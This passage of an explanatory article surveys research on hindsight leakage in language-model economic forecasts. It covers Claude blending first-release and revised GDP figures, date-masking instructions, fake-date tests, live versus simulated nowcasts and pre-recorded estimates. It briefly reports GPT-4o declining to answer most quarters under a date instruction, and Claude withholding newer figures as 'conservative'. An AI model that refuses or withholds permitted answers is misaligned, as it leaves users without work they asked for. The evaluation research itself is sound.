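Claude recalled some series much more accurately than others. For the 2010s, the root-mean-squared error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for output growth and 2.60 for industrial production. Claude's growth figures followed recessions and recoveries but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings. For most series, the errors roughly doubled over the year before Claude's training data ended in April 2024, possibly because less had been written about those months.

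### A blend of two versions

For output growth, Crane and colleagues asked for the "fully revised" value and, separately, for the first release. They compared each answer with the version they had asked for:

| Decade | Error when asked for the first release | Error when asked for the revised value |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.62 | 3.12 |
| 1970s | 3.11 | 3.54 |
| 1980s | 2.55 | 2.36 |
| 1990s | 1.36 | 1.12 |
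| 2000s | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| 2010s | 0.55 | 1.07 |

For the 2010s, Claude's error was about half as large for first releases as for revised values. Crane and colleagues suggest this may be because online news mostly reports first releases.

They then used a regression to find out which published version the answers resembled, with data from 1980 to 2019:

Claude's answer = *w* · first release + (1 − *w*) · revised value + error

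If Claude kept the versions apart, *w* would be 0 when the question asked for the revised value and 1 when it asked for the first release. The estimates were 0.41 and 0.66:

| Version requested | Weight on the first release | Weight on the revised value |
|---|---|---|
| Revised value | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| First release | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Suppose the agency first reported growth of 2.0% and later revised it to 3.0%. With these weights, Claude would answer about 2.6% when asked for the revised value and 2.3% when asked for the first release. Changing the question moves the answer in the right direction, but by only a quarter of the true difference.

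The weights describe an average tendency and cannot predict individual answers, which typically missed the weighted average by about 1.4 points. The regression fitted better when the weights did not have to add up to 1. This version also shows how Claude understated extremes. If both published figures had output shrinking at a rate of 3%, the predicted answer to the question about revised data would be a fall of only 1.7%.

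The regression also can't show how the blend arises. Claude may have remembered the first release for some quarters and the revised value for others, or switched between them across the ten answers the researchers averaged. It may also have remembered neither number and estimated growth from a general impression of the period. Such an estimate would resemble both versions because both measure the same economy.

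In each case, an evaluator could mistake memory for forecasting skill. Suppose the evaluator asks Claude to play a forecaster on the day of the 2.0% release and estimate the eventual figure. An answer of 2.6% would look like an excellent nowcast, because it is much closer to the revised 3.0% than the agency's initial 2.0% was.

Data from later quarters may also affect the answers. Crane and colleagues again asked Claude for first releases, this time telling it not to use data from after the quarter in question. They then tested whether its errors were related to how far the next quarter's growth differed from professional forecasts. For 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, each percentage point of growth above the forecast was associated with an answer 0.16 points higher, after adjusting for recent and expected growth. The relationship was not significant without those adjustments, and they call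 the evidence preliminary.

### Which figures were already out?

To simulate a past forecaster, a model also has to know which figures were public on a given day. For each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked Claude to imagine it was 5 p.m. and name the latest month with available data. They did this for 13 monthly indicators, again ten times each.

An indicator counted as a problem on a given day if more than half of the answers cited a figure that had not yet come out. Each indicator was a problem on fewer than 7% of days, but the mistakes fell on different days, so at least one indicator was a problem on 20.2% of days. Many mistakes were near misses. For example, the US jobs report for December 2014 came out unusually late, on 9 January, and Claude treated it as available about a week earlier.

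Claude more often made the opposite mistake and named an old figure when a newer one was out. In some responses, Claude said it was being "conservative". The researchers therefore told Claude to name the newer figure whenever it was at least 51% sure. This improved accuracy for construction spending but reduced it for consumer prices, where Claude now named unpublished figures more often.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

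Claude Sonnet 3.5 dates from June 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it. Nobody appears to have published the same regression for a current model, so the weights of 0.41 and 0.66 may not describe today's systems.

Even models of the same age differed. In *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025), GPT-4o recalled first releases of US output growth from 1990 to September 2023 with an average error of only 0.15 points. Crane and colleagues suspect that the model or the prompt explains the difference. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4o's remaining errors tended towards revised values.

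The closest evidence on newer models concerns details other than a figure's version. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 1,300 settled prediction-market questions from 2023 and 2024. A response earned 1 point for the right outcome with accurate supporting facts, 0.5 for the right outcome with factual errors, and 0 for a wrong outcome. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.87 across models and subjects, and economics was among the highest-scoring subjects.

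In one example, a model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but dated the ceremony a week late. The version of an economic figure is a similar detail, so newer models may still confuse versions even when they remember roughly what happened.

### Telling a model to ignore the future

Many researchers have tested models' forecasting on past events by telling a model to imagine it is an earlier date. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, reported that Google's PaLM forecast US inflation for 2019–23 more accurately than professional forecasters in most years. But these years fell within the model's training period, so information about the outcomes in its training data may explain part of the result.

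Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested whether an instruction could prevent this. They told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for output growth in the 51 quarters from early 2011 to September 2023, all before its training data ended. The result depended on where they put the instruction:

| Location of the instruction | Quarters answered | Average error, in points | Correctly above or below 2.5% |
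|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 50 | 0.05 | 98% |
| User's message only | 18 | 0.61 | 67% |
| Both | 13 | 0.59 | 69% |

With the instruction only in the system prompt, GPT-4o was as accurate as it was for the years before 2010. For quarters after its training data actually ended, its average error was 0.95 points and only 40% of its answers were on the correct side of 2.5%, though this covers at most six quarters. With the instruction in both places, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters, so the wording had an effect.

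Refusals and larger errors still don't prove that a model told to ignore information from after a chosen date has done so. The evaluator wants to know how the same model would have answered if its developers had trained it only on text from before that date. A correct answer could be a good forecast or a memory, and a wrong answer could be a forecasting error or an imitation of what forecasters believed at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, answers given under such an instruction provide no information about how the model would have answered without the later text.

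Removing names and dates from the input is not reliable either. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o anonymised remarks that company executives had made to investors, it recognised Apple every time and usually named the right quarter. It identified only 31% of the smaller companies, but a model that fails to name a company may still remember what happened next.

### Changing only the date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) found an indirect way to detect the influence of later knowledge. They gave a model the same economic statistics under two different dates. One prompt gave the date as May 2005, the Federal Reserve's interest rate as 3.0%, growth as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%, and asked for the interest rate a year later. The other gave the same numbers but dated them February 2030. Both told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 apart from these statistics.

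A model that followed the instruction should give similar forecasts in both cases, because it would have no specific information about either 2005 or 2030. Eliseev and Seleznev repeated the comparison for interest rates, inflation and growth at 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed on all three variables, and the differences were statistically significant even after correction for the number of comparisons.

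The gaps were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the November 2008 statistics, all three models gave lower forecasts under the real date than under the fake one, usually because they recognised the start of a recession. Given the May 2021 statistics, they forecast higher growth under the real date because they recognised the recovery from the pandemic.

These examples do not necessarily involve hindsight, since a forecaster in November 2008 also knew about the crisis. The models may have used information up to the forecast date instead of stopping at the earlier date. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran a second test in which the two dates were the same, and all three models failed again. In one answer dated August 2008, Qwen3 showed clear hindsight by referring to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

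The second test can also detect what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. A model may know a lot about August 2008 that was public at the time, such as speeches and news reports. It will know much less about months after its training, so its accuracy on past dates can overstate its future accuracy even if nothing leaks.

A model could also fail the test because it reacts to dates. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for different dates after the models' release. These also differed from each other, but usually much less than the forecasts for real and fake dates did. A model could pass the test and still be using hindsight, since later knowledge could influence both forecasts equally.

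### Simulated and live forecasts

Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, compared simulated forecasts with real ones. From 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour for US inflation in the current month and the next twelve. Later they put the same question with imagined dates from January 2019 to April 2024. The table compares GPT-4 Turbo's estimates for the current month with the Cleveland Fed's:

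| Months | Type of test | GPT-4 Turbo's average squared error | Cleveland Fed's | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023 | Simulated, before the assumed end of training data | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | Simulated, after it | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 |
| May 2024 to June 2025 | Live | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's error was smallest in the live period, but inflation was also much steadier then. Relative to the Cleveland Fed, it did far worse on months after its training data ended than on earlier ones. It got the direction of change wrong in 54% of the live months, compared with 24% of the months in the first row.

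One set of answers points directly to a leak. When Alam and colleagues set the date to May 2021 and asked for inflation in May 2022, 17.5% of the forecasts were exactly 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure for May 2022 was 8.5%.

Leakage does not explain the whole gap between simulated and live results. The live model had no web access and its knowledge was at least several months old, while the Cleveland Fed used current data. The comparison therefore reflects the loss of both hindsight and recent information. When Alam and colleagues added web search results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but did not necessarily become more accurate.

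### Asking about events after training

An evaluator can avoid this kind of leakage by asking only about figures published after a model's training cutoff, as rolling benchmarks do with news. But the cutoff is often uncertain. For GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI gave April 2023 in one place and December 2023 in another. Eliseev and Seleznev recommend using the model's release date instead, which is safer but leaves fewer questions.

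Economic data accumulate slowly, with only four new figures a year for quarterly output growth. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against using a few new figures to confirm the results of a larger test on older data, because a small sample may not reveal even a large advantage from memory. Waiting for revised figures, which can take nearly two years for US jobs, leaves even fewer figures to test on.

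### Models trained only on older text

Some researchers train models only on text from before a fixed date. The ChronoGPT family has a separate version trained on text up to the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. When a test is set in 2012, researchers can use the version whose training text ends in 2011, which cannot have learned what happened next. Any revisions to earlier years' figures in that text were already public by then, so they don't count as leaks.

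These models are small, at about 1.5 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of how well a leading model would forecast. They are more useful as a baseline for measuring memory. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether the first release of US output growth for that quarter was above or below 2%. The score was the probability that a model rated a randomly chosen strong quarter higher than a randomly chosen weak one, so blind guessing would score 0.5.

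The ChronoGPT version with training data ending in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, which that data could not have covered. A model can apparently score above 0.5 just by associating certain dates with strong growth. An evaluator who took 0.5 as the baseline might mistake such a score for evidence of memory.

Six of seven modern open models scored significantly higher than a baseline that used the appropriate ChronoGPT version for each date. This is good evidence that they remembered something about past growth. The results don't show that larger models remember more, because their lead over the 2024 version of ChronoGPT could have been due to chance.

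Memory can also be present without visibly improving forecasts. Arunkumar and colleagues fed the models' readings of Federal Reserve documents into nowcasts for 50 quarters. Their test could reliably detect a leak only if it changed the error by about 9–13%, and the differences they found were only a few percent. Similar accuracy with and without a suspect model is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked.

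Models with fixed training cutoffs could also help explain the blend that Crane and colleagues found. A model whose training text ends between the first release and the revision cannot have memorised the revised value. If its answers still leaned towards that value, something other than memory of it would have to be the cause, such as a general impression of the economy.

### Recording answers before publication

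The most direct way to prevent hindsight is to record a model's answer before the figure exists. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 16 US indicators over six months. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models searched the web and gave a new estimate every hour until the official release.

GPT-5 tied overall with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional economists. GPT-4 Turbo did much worse, but it was tested on different indicators and scored differently. Zhao and colleagues gave more weight to indicators that usually move share prices, and GPT-5's performance varied widely from one indicator to another, so the tie does not mean that it matched the economists on every indicator.

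Zhao and colleagues also let the models keep estimating for five days after each release, and the estimates quickly settled on the published number. An answer recorded even an hour late could therefore come from a search rather than a forecast. Each answer needs a reliable time stamp, and the evaluator has to keep the original answers, because nobody can repeat the test once the figure is public.

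This method tests only the value the evaluator asked for. Zhao and colleagues scored the estimates against the official release, so their results do not show whether GPT-5 could predict later revisions. To test that, an evaluator would have to record a separate prediction of the mature value, as in Ahmed's protocol, and wait for the agency to publish that value.
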